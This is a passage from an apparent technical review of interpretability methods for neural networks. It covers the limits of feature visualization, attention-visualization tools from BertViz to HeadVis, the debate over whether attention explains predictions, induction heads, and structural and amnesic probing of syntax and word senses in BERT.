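Even for a weighted sum of two pixels, the synthesized images show the sign of each weight but not its size. The functions 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ and 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1 both reach their maximum of 3 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of −2 when the colours are reversed, so they produce the same images. But when both pixels are white, the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0, on opposite sides of the midpoint of their range, 0.5.

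These are worst-case results. A "no" in the table means that for nearly every function there is another with the same extreme inputs that behaves very differently, not that training often produces such units. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study predicted activations with accuracy well above chance, which is possible if real units tend to behave as people expect. That study also used an easier task, with one photograph chosen for very high activation and one for very low. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people can be right about a given unit, but point out that viewers have no known way to tell in advance which units they will misjudge. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often training produces well-behaved units, which is an open question.

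The theorem also assumes that the viewer sees only the extremes. It still applies when the viewer sees strongly activating photographs, since two functions can share their top ten inputs and differ everywhere else. Measurements across the whole range help because they supply the missing values. Cammarata and colleagues made such measurements using drawings that varied continuously in angle and radius.

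Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations are misleading but its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes. They advise outside auditors not to rely on feature visualizations.

### Better priors, simpler units and text

The same researchers still consider feature visualization useful for exploration. They advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis, and recommend combining it with photographs from the dataset, as Olah and his co-authors already did. The studies of curve detectors and the Activation Atlas fit this advice, since in both cases researchers got an idea from the pictures and tested it with separate experiments.

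Fel and colleagues (2023) observed that older methods struggle with deeper networks. Their method treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. It fixes the strengths at values typical of photographs and lets the optimizer change only the positions, which rules out most of the noise without a separately trained generator. In *VITAL* (2025), Görgün, Schiele and Fischer guide the optimizer with statistics of the activations that real images produce inside the network. This more directly addresses the gap that the sanity check exposed. The theorem still applies to both methods, because even a more natural image shows only what maximizes the unit's activation.

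Another possibility is to make the units more linear, since the theorem suggests that such units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues compared human scores for 84 units with how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of optimization. Units whose gradients turned less tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. A second measure of linearity showed no relationship, so they regard the evidence as very preliminary.

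The method has been much less successful with language. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler tried to apply it to BERT, a transformer that reads text. An optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make the word "cat" slightly more like "dog" and still have a word. It has to adjust embeddings or blends of many tokens instead, and the result usually doesn't correspond to real text. Replacing each blend with the nearest real token changes the input and may eliminate the high activation. For language models, researchers have therefore relied mainly on feature dashboards, which use real text.

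## Attention views, from BertViz to HeadVis

A transformer computes attention patterns for every sentence it processes, so visualizing them does not require synthesizing an input, the step that makes feature visualization hard to apply to text. The patterns show where an attention head takes information from, but people have often treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the model's answer.

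### How a head computes its weights

A head multiplies the residual stream *x* at each position by two learned matrices, *Q* and *K*. The results are a query, *q*ᵢ = *Qx*ᵢ, for the position that receives information, and a key, *k*ⱼ = *Kx*ⱼ, for each position that might supply it. The head scores each pair by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length *d*:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

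The softmax function then turns the scores for position *i* into positive weights that add up to 1:

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*s*ᵢₗ)

When *A*ᵢⱼ is high, researchers say that position *i* "attends to" position *j*. Suppose the text is "The cat sat", *d* is 4 and the query at "sat" is (2, 1, 0, 0).

| Word | Key | Dot product | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
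| cat | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| sat | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

The weights depend on competition between positions. Without "cat", the weight on "sat" would rise to 0.73, although its score would still be 1.

### BertViz and exBERT

The larger of the two original BERT models has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so a single input produces 384 attention patterns. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, which shows these patterns at three scales. Its head view writes the text in two columns and joins each word on the left to the words it attends to, with heavier lines for larger weights. Some heads in GPT-2 Small had patterns that Vig could describe at a glance, such as linking items in a list or the parts of an acronym. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows that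 head 11 in layer 4 of the same model attends mainly to the previous word. Such descriptions concern only the attention weights, so anyone can check them by trying more sentences.

The model view shows a thumbnail of every head. When the input is a pair of sentences, heads that link one sentence to the other stand out by their cross-hatched lines. The neuron view breaks each score into the products of matching query and key coordinates. In the example above, the first coordinate supplies the whole score for "cat" and the second the whole score for "sat". Vig used this view on a GPT-2 head whose weights decrease with distance. The queries were nearly the same for every word but the first, so the weights hardly depended on content, and a few coordinates seemed to produce the decrease. He suggested that changing those coordinates would control how far back the head attends, but did not test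 this.

In another example, Vig had GPT-2 continue "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same text ending in "He". The continuations implied that "she" was the nurse and "he" the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", and Vig proposed this head as a possible source of gender bias. The continuations alone are evidence of bias on this prompt. The attention pattern only suggests a cause, because other heads may make the same link and the weights do not show what information this head moved to the pronoun. Ablating the head and rerunning both prompts would test this proposal.

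Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) warned that attention alone can mislead, and their tool *exBERT* combines attention views with a corpus search like the one in LSTMVis. The user selects a word, and the tool finds the 50 words with the most similar context embeddings in an annotated text, *The Wizard of Oz* in their examples. The user can also search by the output of chosen heads. Hoover et al. hid the word "escape" from BERT in a sentence about a girl who ran to a pub "to escape the din of her city". Early in the network, the hidden word's vector resembled those of punctuation and words like "the". By layer 6, it mostly resembled those of verbs. The outputs of the layer-5 heads already matched verbs, and in 18 of the 50 matches the most attended word was the verb's direct object, as "din" is here. No single head had this pattern, but heads 6 and 9 together roughly reproduced it.

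Another of Hoover and colleagues' findings has a simpler explanation than the one they give. Starting from "of" in "of her city", they searched for other words where the same head produced similar output. The head attended to the next word in all 50 matches, and many of the matches were prepositions followed by possessives such as "his" or "its". They concluded that the head had learned to detect this pattern. But a head that always copies the next word would copy "her" here, so the search would find other words followed by a possessive.

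### AttentionViz: queries and keys in one plot

BertViz draws one input at a time. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Viégas and Wattenberg's lab at Harvard, instead plots the queries and keys from about 200 sentences together, with one scatterplot for each of a model's 144 heads. The user can choose t-SNE, UMAP or PCA for the projection, which is meant to place each query near the keys it attends to.

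Raw query and key vectors often form separate clouds, so Yeh and colleagues made two adjustments that leave the attention weights unchanged. They added the same vector *v* to every key, which adds *q* · *v* to every score for a given query, and the softmax cancels this shared constant. They also multiplied the queries by a number *c* and divided the keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. After these adjustments, the average rank correlation between query–key distance and dot product was −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. These figures use cosine distance between the vectors before projection, so the projection may weaken the relationship further.

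Several heads in BERT's third layer appeared as spirals. Colouring one spiral by position showed that words ran in order from the outside in, and the sentence view confirmed that each word attended to the next. For a vision transformer, the researchers made images of colour and brightness gradients and found one head that grouped patches by hue and another that grouped them by brightness. In a third head, each patch attended only to itself. The researchers checked that head's weights directly and found that its query and key matrices were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94.

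One expert who tried the tool liked the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The user can check claims about where a head attends against the attention weights, as Yeh and colleagues did. The plot omits the value vectors, so it doesn't show what information the head moves.

The researchers also found that queries and keys had very different lengths in many GPT-2 heads, which none of their experts could explain. Under their scaling argument, this difference doesn't affect the trained model's attention, because one could remove it by rescaling. It may matter during training, since a later paper linked uncontrolled query and key lengths to instability.

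### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether words with high attention weights can be treated as the reasons for a model's prediction. None of their models was a transformer. In the main version, two LSTMs processed the text in opposite directions, producing one activation per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these activations, which the model used to make its prediction.

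Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the attention ranking with the other two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with deletion. When they replaced the LSTMs with a simpler network that handles each word separately, the average τ with the gradient rose to about 0.65. They suggest that the LSTMs cause the low agreement, because the activation at one word can contain information from the whole text. A high weight at the position of "waste" may therefore reflect other words in the review.

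Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative review, the model put high weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", that gave the same probability. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the probability by only 0.006.

A three-word review shows how this can happen. Suppose each word's activation contributes a score, and the model converts the weighted average of the scores into a probability with the logistic function. If every activation already reflects the whole review, the scores might be −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7, and any set of weights gives a probability of about 0.01. If the scores are 0, 0 and −9, the probability depends on the weights. It is about 0.01 with half the weight on the third word and 0.5 with none on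 it. Jain and Wallace found something like this second case in hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determine the prediction and shuffling the weights changed the predictions considerably.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text and no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They first fixed all the weights to be equal. This hardly reduced performance on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets as poor tests of attention. They then trained complete models to match the original predictions with different attention. This worked, although the new weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace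 had found.

In their most informative experiment, they gave different sets of fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. Weights that pick out useful words should help this network too. The table gives the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, for each set of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
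|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every dataset, and on three of the four they were far more useful than the alternatives. This suggests that they tend to mark words that matter for the task, but it does not establish that the LSTM model relied on those words in a given prediction. Shuffling the weights is an intervention on that model, and for many texts it made little difference. That result holds even if the model would never produce the shuffled weights itself. The two papers are therefore compatible, and a high weight is a reasonable clue that a word is relevant but weak evidence that it caused the prediction.

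The dispute has continued. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions rest mainly on experiments rather than theory. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that later formal arguments against attention are wrong. They isolate an "efficient" part of the attention matrix and report that it is necessary and sufficient for the output in context-dependent tasks. Even on their account, the raw attention matrix needs further analysis before it can explain a prediction.

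### Induction heads

Researchers have tested induction heads much more thoroughly. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer transformers and worked out the mechanism, which needs two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the residual stream at "sat" contains the information that "cat" came just before. The second head is the induction head. Its query at the second "cat" matches the key at "sat", so it attends there and copies "sat" to the output.

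*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. The tokens are random so that ordinary knowledge of language can't help predict them. An attention pattern can show only the first property.

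Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, meaning that models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The heads formed at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in this ability, and changes to the architecture that shifted the timing of one also shifted the other. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They rated their evidence for large models as only correlational.

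*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a newer ablation on artificial token sequences. Setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. The experiment leaves open how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning on ordinary text.

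### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

The weights show that an induction head attends to "sat" but not which information in the two streams made query and key match. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this at the AI company Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the stream at the query position as a sum of features *u*, with strengths *a*, and the stream at the key position as a sum of features *w*, with strengths *b*. Because the score is a dot product, it splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for whatever the autoencoder missed:

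*s* ≈ Σ *a* *b* (*Qu* · *Kw*) / √*d*, where the sum runs over all pairs.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In the heads that carried the name forward, an important feature at "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, and they think this is because later heads compensate for the loss. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

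The method explains an attention score rather than an attention weight, so a user who wants to know why one position received the most attention must also inspect the scores of the other positions.

### HeadVis

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) builds these attributions into an interactive tool, which Anthropic released in May 2026. The user starts with a scatterplot of all the heads in a model and can set the axes to measures such as an induction score, the average weight a head gives to the token induction would predict. Clicking a head opens its attention patterns on real text, grouped by strength, so the user sees weak cases as well as the strongest. Other views show a PCA plot and the feature pairs that contribute to any single weight.

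Luger and colleagues used the induction score to find a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. In one poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The attributions paired a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. "Gleam" and "dream" share their spelling as well as their sound, so a pair such as "gleam" and "theme" would be a useful test of whether the head matches sound rather than spelling.

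#### A head with three behaviours

An earlier study of how the model tracks the width of a line of text had described another head, which attended from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed two more behaviours of this head on ordinary text. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

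In PCA plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The researchers had coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, so the colours did not depend on the plots. Nearly all the other examples they looked at also fitted one of the three descriptions.

Even so, the description of the first new behaviour was wrong in one respect. When the researchers put each year into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed this limit, because each showed only individual examples. Luger and colleagues do not explain why the limit falls there.

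A third head came from Kamath and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions, where it helped select the right answer. None of the text that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question. It appeared to pick out whatever content the model was about to repeat, including a speaker's name in a dialogue. Its PCA plots showed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single, general behaviour, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test. They conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across ordinary text.

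#### The city that does not belong

This lesson also applies to their best controlled experiment, which studied a head in the middle of the network. The head attended mostly between places, people and teams, with no obvious rule. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. When the researchers wrote sentences to explore this, "Europe" attended to Zambia, the only country in a list that was not European.

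They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with 20% expected by chance. The query and key vectors suggest how the head does this. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to those of foreign cities (0.01). In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were mildly similar, so the head's matrices reverse the relationship.

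On real text the rule was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended with a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The attributions showed a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had copied it there from the name of a Zambian charity. Jain and Wallace's warning about LSTMs applies here too, since the weight on that position had little to do with the word "a".

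When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. They also tried 51 other African countries, for which the median weight was 0.27. A typical change of country therefore accounts for about three quarters of the fall, and only the rest is specific to Zambia. The experiments support the rule as part of what the head does, but they do not show how it affects the model's answers, because the researchers measured the head's attention and not the model's output.

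This case depended on typing in new sentences, which is harder to do outside Anthropic. Anthropic's public code, *headvis*, can display precomputed results by itself, but users must complete the server themselves to run new prompts and attributions. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

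#### PCA as a source of hypotheses

Luger and colleagues use PCA only to generate hypotheses about a head. When a head computes its scores, it may hardly use the directions that PCA keeps, and two behaviours may differ only in directions that the plot leaves out. For the head with three behaviours, a more direct test, which nobody has yet done, would be to build a separate head for each behaviour and check that together they reproduce the original.

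In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues (2026) tested such a plot in a small artificial case. They trained a single head to find the one item that matched a query on two hidden properties. To locate the first property, they compared keys that matched the query on it with keys that did not, keeping the second property the same. For each group, they averaged *qk*ᵀ, the table of products of query and key coordinates. The difference between the two averages isolates the directions that the head uses to match the first property.

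In one model, the first property consisted of three values, each −1 or 1, so its eight possible combinations formed the corners of a cube. A PCA plot of queries and keys along the recovered directions showed exactly these eight corners, with matching queries and keys at the same corner. The researchers then swapped two keys' coordinates along the directions for both properties. All the attention moved from the original item to the other, while swaps along the same number of random directions moved much less attention.

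They have since applied the method to the openly available language models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The method requires a researcher to name the property in advance, so it can test a guess about a head but will not find a behaviour nobody has thought of. In the artificial task, it also failed to recover the correct number of directions when the head had too few dimensions to keep the two properties separate.

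## Word senses and parse trees in BERT

Attention moves information between words, and the context embeddings hold the result. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues at Google, including Viégas and Wattenberg, visualized these embeddings for BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of each word. They looked in the embeddings for the grammar of a sentence and the meanings of its words, and followed most of their visualizations with measurements.

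### Parse trees as distances

The work on grammar started with a result by two Stanford researchers. Linguists often describe a sentence with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an introduction to the Stanford work, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it is next to "was" in the sentence.

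Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the distances between context embeddings match these counts. Their structural probe is a matrix *B*. For words with context embeddings *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, it predicts that the number of links between them is

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts *B* to bring the predictions close to the true counts in a collection of annotated sentences. To turn the predictions for a new sentence into a tree, the researchers connected all its words using the smallest possible total distance. With BERT-large, this recovered 82.5% of the links. Joining each word to the next recovered 48.9%, and the same probe on a recurrent network with random weights recovered 59.8%. That network mixes information between words without having learned any grammar, so the gap of more than 20 points reflects what BERT learned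 in training. A matrix with 64 to 128 output dimensions was enough, although the embeddings have 1,024.

### Why the squared distance fits

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance worked better than ordinary distance, but left the reason open. Coenen and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Ordinary distance can't represent a word with three dependents, because each dependent would have to be at distance 1 from the word and 2 from the other dependents. Any two dependents would then have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for all three pairs at once.

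The theorem is that any tree of *n* words can be placed in *n* − 1 dimensions so that the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them. To prove it, we put the root at the origin and give each of the *n* − 1 links its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. We then place every other word one unit from the word it depends on, along the axis of their link. The path between two words that are *m* links apart has *m* steps of length 1, each along a different axis, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between the words is *m*.

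In "ate the apple", "apple" depends on "ate" and "the" depends on "apple", so the tree is a chain of three words. The construction places "ate" at (0, 0), "apple" at (1, 0) and "the" at (1, 1).

| Pair | Links | Squared distance | Ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ate, apple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| apple, the | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ate, the | 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 1.41 |

Coenen and colleagues call this a Pythagorean embedding and proved that for any power below 2, some tree has no such placement. A network could get nearly the same result without reserving an axis for every link by using a random step for each one, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In 1,024 dimensions, two words four links apart would have a squared distance of 4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

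The theorem helps explain the squared distance, but it does not predict that training will produce such an arrangement. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) also objected that the theorem covers one tree at a time, whereas Hewitt and Manning's single matrix works for a whole collection of sentences.

### Drawings of single sentences

Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to embeddings from layer 16 of BERT-large and drew the results with PCA to see how closely BERT matches the ideal. They joined linked words with lines, coloured by how far the distance between the words was from its true value. For "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", they drew BERT's version next to three comparisons: the exact Pythagorean tree, a tree built from random steps, and a set of random points. BERT's version clearly resembled the two trees.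 The resemblance is partly a product of the probe, which had been trained to find trees. The 82.5% score is better evidence than the drawing because it covers a full test set.

In the drawings, prepositions sat unexpectedly close to the words they relate to, so the researchers measured the average squared length of a link for each grammatical relation. This average should always be 1, but it ranged from around 1.2, for example between a verb and its particle ("give up"), to 2.5 for relations such as those within fixed multiword expressions. The researchers suggest that BERT represents a quantity that dependency grammar lacks. But the lengths also depend on the probe, which fits one matrix to every pair of words and may simply fit some relations worse than others.

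*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* looks for grammar in the attention patterns of BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each pair of words, the 144 attention weights from one word to the other go into a linear classifier, called an attention probe. The probe distinguished grammatically linked pairs from unlinked ones with 85.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A second classifier was 71.9% accurate at identifying which of 30 relations joined a linked pair, where always naming the most common relation would give about 12%.

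A reviewer pointed out that the 85.8% score was not compared with scores from other features. Word order is an obvious feature to test. Nearly half of all links join neighbouring words, so a rule that counts only neighbours as linked would probably score around 70%, and some attention heads do little more than attend to a neighbour. The classifier's results also varied widely between relations, from 97% of the objects of prepositions found to only 8% of adverbial clauses.

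### The clusters for "die"

Coenen and colleagues built an interactive tool for exploring word meanings in BERT. The user types a word, and the tool finds 1,000 sentences containing it from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. BERT-base processes each sentence, and the tool uses UMAP to plot the word's context embeddings from a layer the user chooses. The plot for "die" had three well-separated clusters, each for a different meaning. Within one cluster, a sentence's position seemed to depend on how many people had died.

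UMAP can exaggerate gaps between clusters, so the researchers tested whether the senses were separated in the original 768 dimensions. Using texts in which annotators had marked the sense of each word, they averaged the context embeddings for each sense to get its centroid. To classify a word in a new text, they chose the sense with the nearest centroid, or the most common sense if the word had not appeared in the training data. This simple method had an F1 score of 71.1 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense and 70.1 for the best earlier system.

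This confirms, without relying on a drawing, that BERT's embeddings separate word senses. The researchers did not test the apparent scale of deaths, though a reviewer asked for more on it. All the sentences came from Wikipedia, and a pattern in BERT's activations can disappear in text from another source.

Coenen and colleagues next asked whether information about senses occupies only part of the embedding space. They trained a matrix to move embeddings of the same sense closer together and those of different senses farther apart, and compared it with random matrices of the same size. The table gives the percentage of senses classified correctly after each matrix reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions.

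| Dimensions | Trained matrix | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (full size) | 71.26 | 70.74 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 |

A trained projection onto 128 dimensions does as well as all 768. But a random projection onto 128 scores less than two points lower, because random projections roughly preserve distances, so the trained result is weak evidence that information about senses lies in a special region. At 16 dimensions, the trained projection beats the random one by more than four points, which is better evidence that some directions carry more information about senses than others.

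They also conjectured that BERT keeps meaning and grammar in separate subspaces. They multiplied the word-sense matrix by the grammar matrix and examined the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions. The values fell to zero faster for the product than for either matrix alone, which they took as a sign that the two matrices use perpendicular directions. But the values can also fall faster when both matrices use the same directions. For example, if a matrix has singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, its product with its own transpose has values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01. One reviewer also found little evidence for separate subspaces.

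### Joining two sentences

If context determines where an embedding lies, changing the context should move it. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "He thereupon went to London" and "He went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". Before and after joining, they divided the word's similarity to the centroid of its own sense by its similarity to the centroid of the other sense. In the final layer, the average ratio fell from 1.43 for separate sentences to 1.28 for joined ones, and the share of words closer to the wrong centroid rose from 2.43% to 8.23%.

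Adding a random sentence did not change the ratios, so the extra length did not cause the effect. This control also helps address a weakness in the design. Each sense's centroid was an average of all its occurrences, apparently including the ones under test, which would make the error rate for separate sentences unrealistically low.

A human reader easily distinguishes the two uses of "went", but Coenen and colleagues suggest that attention absorbs meaning from neighbouring words indiscriminately. Their experiment shows that context shifts the embedding in a predictable direction. They did not measure whether BERT's predictions also changed.

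### What the probe contributes

The classifiers and matrices in these experiments were all trained on labelled examples, so they might have learned the task themselves instead of using information already represented in BERT. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same probe on a control task with random labels, for example by assigning each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary part of speech. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its scores on the real and control tasks. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on arbitrary ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its ability to memorize. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

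*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this measure. Its probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points lower than on real ones, although other tests indicated that the probe learned little by itself. The paper disputes the assumption that embeddings can't help a probe predict random labels. For instance, an embedding usually identifies its word, and the word determines the arbitrary label. Control tasks remain a common baseline, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the answer to the concern that a probe may learn the task by itself.

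A probe may also use word meanings to predict grammar. "Dog", "chased" and "cat" suggest a subject, a verb and an object in almost any order. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested for this with sentences that had English grammar but invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes performed worse on these than on ordinary sentences.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found a different shortcut in structural probes of BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which tend to link words that are close together. Separating a subject from its verb by three words reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points, and the probes did no better than the raw activations on the most deeply nested links in ordinary text. Overall, the probes still clearly beat the baselines, and a word's predictability made little difference.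 The predictability result suggests less reliance on meaning than the Jabberwocky test does, but an unexpected real word is a milder challenge than an invented one.

### Changing the grammar inside BERT

Even a perfect probe would show only that BERT's embeddings contain the information, not that BERT uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the embeddings. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT-base's final embeddings, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until a new classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time, because in this version of the test the word was left in the input.

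| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
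| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did no harm, so high probe accuracy does not imply that BERT uses the information. Parts of speech clearly mattered. Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency types matter too, but the evidence is weak, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys almost everything. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing random directions did exactly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports a retest in which random removal did more damage than the original procedure in two of three cases. Random removal did not do more damage than two more precise removal methods.

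Changing one piece of information does less damage than removing it. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues gave BERT sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy" with "is" hidden. To choose "is" over "are", BERT has to recognize that the verb lies outside the clause "the officers love". The researchers found eight directions in BERT's activations that separate words inside such clauses from words outside, and moved the hidden verb's activation to the "inside" side. The probability of the wrong verb rose by up to 14 percentage points. It did not change significantly when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and random directions did not produce the same pattern.

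A probe could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but in BERT-base the change had the expected effect only in the middle layers. Information can therefore be available throughout a network but affect the answer only at some layers.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) intervened on the tree distances themselves. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", the missing verb is "were" if the woman saw both falling, and "was" if "the dog was falling" is a separate statement. They adjusted BERT-large's embeddings until a distance probe recovered one tree or the other, then ran the remaining layers to predict the missing verb. Adjusting the embeddings to match the tree for the plural reading made plural verbs more likely. General damage to the embeddings is an unlikely explanation for this effect, because both trees required the same kind of adjustment.

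This is the most direct evidence that BERT uses something like the geometry Coenen and colleagues drew. But probes with several layers changed the answers more effectively than the linear one, and a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, the probes recovered the grammar just as well, but changing it hardly affected the answers. The word senses still need a comparable test, such as moving "bark" from its tree sense to its dog sense and checking whether BERT's predictions for nearby words change to match.

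The link between probes and behaviour is also weak across models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) applied three grammar probes to 32 models and tested whether each model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Probe accuracy did not significantly predict overall success on this test, so a high probe score is a poor way to tell which model has better grammar. This doesn't contradict the interventions, since one model can use its trees while another does equally well by different means.

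### Geometry in newer language models

Researchers still use Hewitt and Manning's method, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies it to questions that dependency trees do not cover. Researchers have also recently studied whether different models arrange their embeddings in the same way.

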